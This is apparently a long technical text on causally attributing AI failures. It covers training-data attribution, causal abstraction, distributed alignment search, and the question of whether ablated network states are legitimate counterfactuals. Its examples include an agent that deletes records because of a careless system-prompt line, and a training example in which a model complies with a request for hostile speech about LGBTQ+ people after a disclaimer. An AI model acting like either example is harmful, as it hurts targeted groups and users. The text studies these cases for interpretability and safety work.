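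Correcting a document also has a practical advantage over deleting it, because correction keeps the length of training about the same. Li, Le and colleagues note that deleting data while keeping the number of passes through it fixed reduces the number of training steps, so a measured effect may partly reflect shorter training. Influence functions can estimate the effect of a correction too. Replacing z with a corrected version z′ should change the loss on q by about I(z, q) − I(z′, q).

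But the corrected leaflet is itself a new training text, and the model may improve because of what it learns from that text. The developer could check this by training a third model with an unrelated document in place of the misprint. If the error disappears in that model too, removing the misprint was enough. If it disappears only with the corrected leaflet, the model also needed to learn the right dose.

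Li, Le and colleagues found a training example in which a user asks for a hostile speech about LGBTQ+ people, presented as the record of a fictional future. The response raises safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then complies. This example ranked as the most influential for many sensitive queries that shared little wording with it. The researchers suggest replacing such responses with refusals and testing the model again, but do not report doing so. Deleting the example would remove an instance of compliance from the training data, while replacing its response would also add an instance of refusal.

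Deleting the training examples that an attribution method ranks as most responsible for a harmful output can also remove examples that teach the model to refuse. When Jiao and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the training data, an attribution method called LESS became worse at finding the harmful examples, because the refusals resemble them in style. Its score for the small model Pythia-1B fell from 0.70 to 0.52.

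The line between removal and replacement isn't always clear. A model that has never seen a certain painting style may still receive prompts that describe it, and the remaining data do not determine how it should respond. Murata and colleagues train the model to treat such a prompt as if it described one of the remaining styles, favoring similar ones, so their "removal" of a style is partly a replacement.

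### What shaped the weights, and what retraining would give

Retraining shows what a different model would do. Someone asking about the deployed model may want to know which documents actually shaped its weights, and retraining does not always reveal that.

Suppose the 250 documents come up one after another during training. The model already predicts "50" after processing the first 100, so the other 150 barely change the weights. If the first 100 had been missing, the model would have learned the same error from the later ones. This case has the same structure as Suzy's and Billy's throws, with the later documents in Billy's place. The drop that *f-INE* reports when an example comes late in training is consistent with this case but does not test it.

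The HP verdict depends on whether the causal model includes variables for the changes that each document made to the weights. Without them, any 151 documents are a joint cause, regardless of order. With them, we can remove one of the first 100 documents and hold the later documents' changes at their actual values of almost zero. The remaining 99 early documents are too few to teach the model the wrong dose, so the removed document is an actual cause by itself. The 150 later documents are not part of any cause.

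TracIn is closer to this historical view, because it follows the training run that actually took place. At each saved stage t, it multiplies the gradients for the training example and the test text, and it weights the result by the learning rate ηₜ, which sets the size of the training steps:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ × g_q(t) · g_z(t)

Each term approximates how much a training step on z would have lowered the loss on q at that stage. A document can get a high score even though removing it would change nothing, because the training set contains many similar documents. The sum also includes early effects that later training may have undone.

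The historical view needs records that many developers may not have kept, such as intermediate versions of the weights and the order of the data. Ley and colleagues propose building models that are easier to trace. In their design, each prediction draws on a small number of learned prototypes, and training ties every prototype to a neighborhood of similar examples. Researchers can remove a behavior without retraining by suppressing a prototype. This shows that the prototype mattered, but further evidence is needed to show that any particular example was responsible for the prototype.

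The historical view better fits a claim about why this deployed model gave the wrong dose. Murata and colleagues acknowledge that their "counterfactual" compares two models and is not a counterfactual about a single case in a structural causal model. A retrained model might also give the correct dose only because its training happened to go differently.

Retraining is the better guide to preventing the next failure. If the developer deleted only the 100 documents that taught the deployed model the wrong dose, the remaining 150 would teach the retrained model the same wrong dose.

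## When does a simple causal model describe a network faithfully?

A network has billions of weights, but the causal models engineers use to explain its failures have only a few variables. In the deleted-records example, the internal description had one feature for the careless line in the system prompt and another for the user's request, and it gave the verdict that the careless line was a cause by itself. That verdict depends on the network having two such variables, with the first suppressing the second. Correct predictions of the output can't establish this, because the text-level equation R = L ∨ U predicts the same outputs without any features.

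Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. The simple model must also predict what happens when someone intervenes inside the network.

### Two routes to the same result

In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues gave this standard a general form, called an exact transformation. It needs two translations. A function τ turns each complete state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and a function ω turns interventions on the detailed model into interventions on the simple one. The transformation is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

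τ(state of the detailed model after i) = state of the simple model after ω(i)

For a simple causal model to describe a network faithfully, intervening in the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a computer, where one model describes hardware operating on bits of memory and the other describes the assembly code that the hardware runs.

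*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation doesn't show where in the network each of the simple model's variables is. Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter relation that does, called constructive abstraction, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). It requires an alignment, which divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups. Each variable in the simple model gets one group and a function that computes its value from the activations in that group. A leftover group holds everything the simple model ignores.

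Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. An engineer who describes an attention head as "active" or "inactive" has merged the head's many activations into one variable and then that variable's values into two. A modeller also meets the informal standard of proportionality by merging values.

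Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the simple model. If the engineer overwrites only one of the head's activations, the value of "active" still depends on the others, so her intervention does not fix that value. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a case like this, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls such an intervention partial. The requirement that both routes agree applies only to interventions that ω can translate.

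### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and an engineer believes that it first works out a + b and then adds c. In this invented example, the network has two activations between its input and its output:

- h₁ = 4(a + b) − 3c
- h₂ = 3(a + b) + 4c
- output = (h₁ + 7h₂) / 25

To test her belief, she chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). She runs the simple model on the base input but replaces the intermediate sum with its value from the source, 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An interchange intervention makes this replacement in both the simple model and the network and compares the results. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching, except that she already has the simple model's prediction of the answer.

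| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 21 | 6 |
| Source input (4, 5, 6) | 18 | 51 | 15 |
| Base input, h₁ from the source | 18 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Base input, h₂ from the source | 3 | 51 | 14.4 |
| Base input, a + b from the source | 27 | 39 | 12 |

Replacing either activation by itself gives the wrong answer, because each holds a mixture of a + b and c. However, (4h₁ + 3h₂)/25 always equals a + b, and (4h₂ − 3h₁)/25 always equals c. In the last row, the engineer changes the first combination to 9 and leaves the second at 3, and the network outputs 12. No alignment that assigns whole activations to variables would have worked, so she has to rotate the coordinates by about 37 degrees and align the rotated coordinates with the variables. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover such distributed variables, since features in real networks are usually spread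 over many neurons.

A single answer of 12 is weak evidence for the sum of a and b in particular. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two numbers would give 12. The source (4, 6, 9) is more informative because replacing a + b gives 13, replacing a + c gives 15, and replacing b + c gives 16.

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tests in which the network's output matches the simple model's. An accuracy of 100 percent means the outputs matched for every intervention tested.

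### Searching for the right directions

Nobody can find the right combination by hand in a layer with hundreds of activations per token. Distributed alignment search, a method from 2023, learns it. The researcher chooses a simple model, a layer, and the number of dimensions k that she thinks the variable occupies. The method then looks for k perpendicular directions in the layer, which form the rows of a matrix R. For each pair of inputs, it replaces the base activations with

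h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

This changes the activations along the chosen directions and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. In the example above, R has a single row, (0.8, 0.6). The base gives R h = 15 and the source gives 45. The difference of 30 adds 24 to h₁ and 18 to h₂, which produces the 27 and 39 in the table.

At first the directions are arbitrary, and the network's answers after the swap are mostly wrong. The method adjusts R step by step to bring those answers closer to the simple model's, while the network's weights stay the same. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs the method has not used.

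Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on a real version of the addition task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then tested seven simple models on each of its 12 layers. Three of the simple models had a variable for one of the numbers, three for the sum of two numbers, and one for the whole sum.

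Up to layer 4, the network held the three numbers separately. By layer 11 it had added them all, and only the causal model with the whole sum fitted. No partial sum fitted every input, but in the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect how it processes the second.

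The model with the whole sum had perfect accuracy at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet done any addition. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. Its variable is the answer itself, and swapping in everything that determines the source's answer always produces that answer. A simple model can therefore score perfectly while specifying almost nothing about how the network works.

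Pîslar and colleagues propose combining simple models. The combined model uses one intermediate sum for some inputs, a different one for others, and none for inputs that no intermediate sum fits. The researcher chooses how accurate the model must be, and a stricter requirement leaves fewer inputs explained. On the addition task and a task in Boolean logic, combined models explained more inputs than single models did at every level of accuracy.

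### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search uses only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit, one can match any network to any algorithm that performs the same task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
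- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail in theory because a small final layer limits which tokens a model can rank first, but in practice models seem able to produce every token.

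The proof works because an alignment map can itself compute what the algorithm computes. Every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from any layer, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and store it as one coordinate. When a researcher swaps that coordinate, the map can convert the result back into activations that make the network produce whatever the algorithm would have produced, and the network contributes only its ability to produce every output.

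This undermines the verdict about the deleted records. In the earlier model, the careless line's feature suppressed the one for the user's request (FU = U ∧ ¬FL). Now reverse the suppression:

- FU = U
- FL = L ∧ ¬FU
- R = FL ∨ FU

In both models, the agent deletes the records whenever the careless line or the user's request is present. But when the line and the request are both present, the only cause is the line in the first model and the request in the second. If the agent's network meets the five assumptions and the alignment map may take any form, both models are faithful abstractions of it. The user could present the first model and the company the second, each with 100 percent accuracy.

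Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily a computer can learn such maps. In one experiment, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to decide whether "do the first two match?" and "do the last two match?" had the same answer. With linear maps, the accuracy for an algorithm that makes these two comparisons separately was high in the early layers and fell sharply in the third, which seems to show where the network stores the two answers. With a flexible non-linear map, the accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the answers were stored. The non-linear map even reached more than 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

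In another experiment, Pythia language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one variable, for whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size even when their weights were random. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model.

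The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. For another algorithm on the lists task, which copies the first list and compares everything at the end, all the maps stayed near 50 percent. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map with too little capacity, since the network seemed to retain the first list.

### Limits on the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues accept that linear maps avoid the problem, but they see a dilemma, because linear maps will miss any variable the network encodes non-linearly, while allowing every map will let researchers find every variable. Earlier researchers faced the same problem with probes, small networks trained to read a variable from another network's activations. A complex enough probe could memorize the answers itself, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe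 should be allowed to be.

The seriousness of the dilemma depends on whether language models encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. However, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts it as a linear representation that needs more than one dimension.

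Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them find features that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking unrelated parts of the network. In one test, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but on harder tasks they failed to find anything meaningful.

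A better safeguard is to test the map on content that was not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. The map had fit those particular names rather than the network's general way of handling names. Their work with random networks suggests also running the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds just as well there, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced.

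In the case of the deleted records, an engineer could fit both models of suppression with linear maps and test each on wordings not used in the search. If only one model still predicted the effects of interventions, and neither fitted an untrained network, she would have good evidence for that model. This evidence depends on an assumption about how networks encode information, but most measurements of things that nobody can observe directly also depend on assumptions.

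### Several explanations of one network

Both models might also pass. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026) conclude in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a successful alignment is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be right.

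Some differences between models that fit a network equally well don't matter. Pîslar and colleagues note that any task has infinitely many algorithms, because one can always add useless steps. A simple model that computes a + b + 1 and later subtracts 1 fits the addition network as well as the original does, and the two agree about whether the first number was a cause of the answer. But the two models of suppression disagree about what the investigators want to know. If neither fails a test that the other passes, the engineer can still report whatever the models agree on, such as the role of the agent's permission to delete files.

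Sun and Toneva test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. Their method starts from the components that matter for a task in each network. It creates variants of each network by altering the other components, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and then compares activations. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network should resemble its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network. The method turns these comparisons into a score from 0 to 1.

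They first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count. The method gave high scores to pairs of networks that used the same algorithm. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the task of predicting which name completes a sentence, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. These results agree with earlier studies that examined the components by hand.

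If a small model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers can study the small one and apply the result to both. An engineer might also check whether an explanation of a failure still holds after the model is updated. But two networks that use the same algorithm on ordinary sentences may still fail differently on an unusual prompt.

### What an accuracy figure refers to

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over the inputs and interventions that a researcher chose to test, and a different choice can give a very different figure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) demonstrates this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The simple model kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, and each test overwrote a random selection of the kept neurons with their values from another picture. The best simple model agreed with the network in 99.0 percent of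 tests when each kept neuron had a 10 percent chance of being overwritten, but in only 68.9 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

A figure based on few tests is also uncertain. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, a researcher who fixes the number of tests in advance needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests to be within ε of the true average with confidence 1 − δ. At 95 percent confidence, that means 738 tests for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point. The formula doesn't hold for someone who watches the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee replaces it with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in the experiments.

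Asiaee states explicitly that the method estimates a score but does not show whether the simple model captures the network's causal structure. With a sufficiently flexible map, the method would correctly certify a high accuracy even for a random network.

### Does the verdict carry over?

Suppose a simple model passes all these checks and implies that X was an actual cause of the failure. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) left the question of how to use actual causation across models for future work. For an exact constructive abstraction, much of the answer follows from the definitions.

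In the earlier example of the main head and its backup, B = ¬M and H = M ∨ B. M = 1 is an actual cause of the harmful token winning (H = 1), with B as the contingency. If the abstraction is exact, setting the main head's whole group of activations to an inactive state while holding the backup's group at its actual values must also make the rival token win in the network. AC2 therefore holds in the network for the main head's activations taken together.

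AC3 may fail, because changing half of those activations might have been enough. If it does, some smaller set of them meets all three conditions. So if the main head was a cause in the simple model, some of its activations were a cause in the network, which is all most engineers need to know.

Something that was not a cause in the simple model may still have been a cause in the network. The network has many more variables, and any of them might serve as a contingency that the simple model can't represent, as one extra feature did for the mention of poison. Verdicts don't always carry over from the network to the simple model either. If a single activation was an actual cause in the network, changing it may be one of the partial interventions that have no counterpart in the simple model.

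In practice, the abstraction is known to be exact only in the cases someone has tested, and those cases have to include the contingency. Suppose the engineer compares the backup model with an alternative in which B = ¬M as before, but a third component always keeps the harmful token ahead, so H = 1 whatever the two heads do.

| Intervention | Does the harmful token win in the backup model? | Does it win in the rival model? |
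|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| Main head made inactive | yes | yes |
| Backup head made active | yes | yes |
| Main head made inactive, backup held inactive | no | yes |

The main head is an actual cause in the backup model but not in the rival. If the engineer tests one head at a time, both models predict the results with 100 percent accuracy. They differ only in the last row, which is the contingency that determines whether the main head counts as a cause. Many reported accuracies come from swapping a single variable, as in the addition experiment with GPT-2, so they don't provide evidence about combinations like this one.

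*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats many definitions of abstraction as special cases of one scheme. The definitions differ in which causal questions must have the same answer in both the simple model and the detailed one. For actual causation, those questions must include what happens when the candidate cause changes and the contingency stays at its actual value.

### One rare failing input

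A simple model can also be accurate on average but wrong about rare failures. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 10,000, and a simple model of the assistant is 90 percent accurate. The model's errors are then 1,000 times as common as the dangerous conversations, so it could be wrong about every one of them. Even a perfect score on 1,000 random conversations would be weak evidence that the model is right about the dangerous ones, because there is a 90 percent chance that the sample contains none.

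A simple model is also more likely to be wrong about the failing conversation than about most others, because researchers usually build these models to explain how a network performs a task correctly. A model of how the assistant looks up doses will output 5 milligrams for a drug whose safe dose is 5 milligrams. If the assistant wrote 50, the model is wrong about that conversation even without any intervention. No candidate cause of the wrong dose can meet even AC1 in this model, because the model doesn't output that dose. The engineer needs a simple model that reproduces the failure. Combined models can help because they allow unusual inputs to have their own causal structure.

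One could demand a worst-case guarantee instead of an average. Geiger and colleagues note that *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures the largest disagreement between two models over all interventions, whereas later definitions average over a chosen distribution. A small maximum would mean that the models nearly agree on every input, including rare ones. But nobody can run a language model on every input to find the maximum. Asiaee's method lets researchers test likely failures more often and then corrects the average for the extra testing. This is a good way to find disagreements, but it can't show that none remain.

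Actual causation concerns one event, so the simple model only has to be right about the failing run and about interventions on it. The engineer can find the alignment on other prompts, leave it unchanged, and then use the failing prompt as the base in every test. These tests should use a wide range of source inputs and hold the contingency at its actual values. If the two models agree in all 200 such tests with randomly chosen sources, she can be 95 percent confident that they disagree in fewer than 1.5 percent of tests of that kind. She shouldn't adjust the alignment on the failing prompt, because an alignment fitted to a single input could make the network match almost any simple model.

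She could also skip the simple model and apply AC2 directly to the network, but any cause she found would be a set of activations with no known meaning. To say that the assistant confused two drugs, for example, she would need evidence that those activations track which drug the user is asking about in other conversations, and that they still did so in the one that failed.

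## Are the network states produced by ablation legitimate counterfactuals?

In the earlier test of a main attention head and its backup, the researcher silenced the main head and held the backup at its recorded output, and the model no longer chose the harmful token. But perhaps no prompt that anyone sends leaves both heads silent. In that case, the network computed its answer from a state it would never have reached on its own, and the result may be a poor guide to what happened in the original run.

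### What to put in a component's place

A researcher who ablates a component has to replace its output with something. The usual choices are:

- zero
- the component's mean output over many prompts
- its output on another input, as in activation patching
- an optimized value, which is a constant chosen to disturb the model's behavior as little as possible

These choices can lead to different verdicts. In an invented example, a head adds 6 points to a harmful token's score in the failing run, and nothing else adds any. On natural prompts, the head adds 4 points half the time and 6 the other half. The table shows which token wins after each replacement, for two possible scores of the rival token.

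| Replacement | Harmful token's score | Winner if the rival has 4.5 | Winner if the rival has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | harmful token | harmful token |
| Value from another input | 4 | rival token | harmful token |
| Mean | 5 | harmful token | harmful token |
| Zero | 0 | rival token | rival token |

If the rival has 4.5 points, the head is a cause, because AC2 needs only one alternative value that prevents the outcome. A researcher who tried only the mean, 5, would miss this. The head also never takes that value. The best-known study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with a name replaced activations with averages that no input produces, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) criticizes it for this. Optimizing the constant would not help here, because the constant closest to 4 and 6 by squared error is also 5.

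If the rival has 3 points, the winner changes only when the head's output is zero, and no natural prompt produces that output. Whether the head was a cause then depends on whether the modeller allows zero as an alternative.

### Does the state have to be possible?

Interventionists don't require that an intervention could happen naturally. The moon causes the tides, for example, even though nobody can remove it. Woodward's conditions restrict how an intervention sets a variable, but they allow any value that leaves the rest of the mechanism intact. Overwriting an activation leaves every weight unchanged, so it seems to meet this requirement fully.

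Critics reply that the same weights can do very different things when their inputs fall outside the usual range. Many artificial neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose one such neuron is inactive on every natural prompt, but zeroing the head activates it, and it then suppresses the harmful token. The weights are unchanged, but the model no longer outputs the harmful token because of a neuron that is never active in ordinary use.

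An interventionist can still say that the head's activity was a cause of the harm, since it kept the neuron silent. It also counts as a cause under the HP definition, because AC2 doesn't restrict how the outcome disappears. A critic would answer that the neuron is silent in every conversation, harmful or harmless, so its silence can't explain why this one went wrong. On this view, the experiment shows a way to stop the harm without explaining how it came about.

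The engineer can check whether the objection applies by repeating the ablation with the neuron held at its recorded value of zero. If the model still doesn't output the harmful token, the head contributed to it by some other route. If the model does output it, the first result depended entirely on the neuron. The engineer needs the former result to claim in an incident report that the head produced the harmful answer. If the company only wants to disable the head permanently, the original ablation is the relevant test, because the repaired model will run in that state.

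### How far interventions stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, measured how far common interventions move a network from its natural states. They examined three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion weights: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a reconstruction built from learned features, and distributed alignment search, which learns directions to swap between runs. With every method, the altered states were further from the natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other.

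Combining parts of two runs almost inevitably produces some divergence from the network's natural states. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this problem. The HP definition requires such combinations whenever a contingency holds one component at its actual value while another changes.

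Divergence can be harmless. If later layers multiply the activations by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the change has no effect on the result. Likewise, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, changing its size does no harm. Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small network that sorts patterns of four activations into classes A and B. It has three hidden neurons:

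- n₁ = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- n₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
- n₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network chooses class A if their sum is above zero. Each class has two natural patterns. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B pattern should turn the pattern into class A.

| Activations | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
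| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B pattern plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B pattern plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered patterns count as class A, so the intervention looks successful. But the first is classified that way only because of n₃, which is inactive for every natural pattern. Averages can also fail in the opposite direction. The mean of the two class A patterns is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which gives a sum of 0, so the network assigns it to class B.

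A hidden pathway can also have effects that show up only in other contexts. In an extended example, another input can push the network towards a third class, C. Normally this input must be at least 1 to do so, but after the intervention any value above 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only low values would miss this side effect.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that later layers cancel out doesn't affect a claim about the final answer, but it could mislead someone studying the intermediate steps. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for telling harmful divergences from harmless ones.

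They try to reduce all divergence by adding a penalty while distributed alignment search learns its directions. The penalty is for the distance between each altered state and the average of natural states that should have the same meaning. With a small penalty, the altered states of a 7-billion-parameter model moved closer to the natural ones without any loss of accuracy. In a small artificial task, the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions also worked better on classes they had not been fitted to. However, smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active, and the penalty doesn't help someone who ablates a head by setting it to zero.

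### The dispute over subspaces

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a hidden pathway that researchers could mistake for the real one. Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

- h₁ = x, which has no connection to the output
- h₂ = 0 on every input, although it is connected to the output
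- h₃ = x, which carries the number to the output

The output is 2h₂ + h₃. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the neurons hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher swaps only the component along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. That component is the average of the two neurons, which is 0.5 in the base and 2.5 in the source, so the swap adds 2 to each. The neurons now hold (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The direction appears to store the number, but the swap works only by activating h₂, which no input activates.

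Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first removes the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeats the swap. Here only h₂ remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears, which reveals the illusion. The second compares how much activations vary along each part of the direction across natural inputs, since a dormant part hardly varies.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful and disputed how often the illusion arises in practice. Networks spread information over many directions, so a direction that looks suspicious may carry part of the real signal.

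Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, address the dispute by comparing the effect of swapping each learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state from the source run. Copying the whole state involves no learning, so it can transfer only what the network itself computed there. In the data of Makelov and colleagues, swapping one illusory direction in an MLP had a larger effect than swapping the MLP's whole output. Swapping the direction lowered the measured preference for the original answer by 46.7 percent, as intended, while swapping the whole output raised it by 8 percent.

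For small changes, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together have an opposite effect. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find such parts. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no demonstrable effect, and at 4,300 of them the search still found a part that had one. Most of these effects were small, with a median of about 4 percent of the effect of changing the whole input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

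This comparison is an easy way to check the size of an effect, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In the three-neuron network, copying the whole state also gives an output of 5, so the illusory direction passes the check. Makelov and colleagues judged another of their directions faithful to the model's computation even though its effect, 140.7 percent, exceeded the 123.6 percent for the whole state. An effect larger than the whole state's is no extra evidence for a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is wrong.

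### Planting hidden pathways

Nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so methods for detecting those that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created cases with known answers by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she".

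Each pathway had 24 units. A unit fired only when activity along some direction exceeded the highest value any test prompt produced, so the pathways never affected the models' ordinary answers. To label a successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, the intervention had given the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

Three of the four types of pathway caused unusual activity in individual neurons. The units were new neurons in one type, drove one existing neuron in another, and drove 64 in the third. In the fourth type, the units drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was abnormal.

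The researchers then scored detectors on how well they separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all the models and both tasks.

| Detector | Unusual individual neurons | Unusual combinations only |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance adjusted for natural variation (Mahalanobis) | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
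| Test proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Forcing later neurons into their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activity to nearby natural patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than chance at detecting interventions that worked through a planted pathway, because these tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which flags a patch as pernicious if it has a large effect and lies far from natural states in Mahalanobis distance. Such a rule would miss a hidden pathway that a small change can trigger.

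The best detectors are based on what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen record each later neuron's range in natural runs that gave the same answer. They then repeat the intervention, force every later neuron back into its range, and measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This resembles holding the silent neuron at zero in the earlier example, but uses a range from many runs instead of a value from one.

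The high scores need some discounting, because forcing a newly planted neuron back to zero is almost the same operation as switching off the pathway, which is how Liu and Chen assigned the labels. They treat the types with unusual individual neurons as a sanity check and those with unusual combinations as the real test, on which no detector was reliable for every model.

Distributed alignment search tended to find the planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on the pathways when these involved unusual individual neurons. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty didn't solve the problem when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal. The search then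 succeeded less often, but at least 92 percent of its remaining successes on that task still depended on the pathways.

In the same four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers barred the search from the strongest directions. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of its 154 successes then relied heavily on such neurons. This check would have caught 80 to 94 percent of planted cases with unusual neurons but at most 2.6 percent of those with unusual combinations. The low rates are therefore some evidence that hidden pathways using unusual neurons are rare, but they reveal almost nothing about pathways using unusual combinations.

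### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

Even when every inserted value is natural, the measured effect of a component can depend on which run receives the value. Noising inserts the component's value from a comparison run into the run under investigation, and denoising does the reverse.

In the earlier example, the main head adds 3 points to the harmful token, and the backup adds 2 if the main head adds nothing. Suppose this happens only on the failing prompt, and neither head adds anything on the comparison prompt.

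| Prompt | Source of the main head's output | Harmful token's score |
|---|---|---|
| Failing | failing prompt | 3 |
| Failing | comparison prompt | 2 |
| Comparison | failing prompt | 3 |
| Comparison | comparison prompt | 0 |

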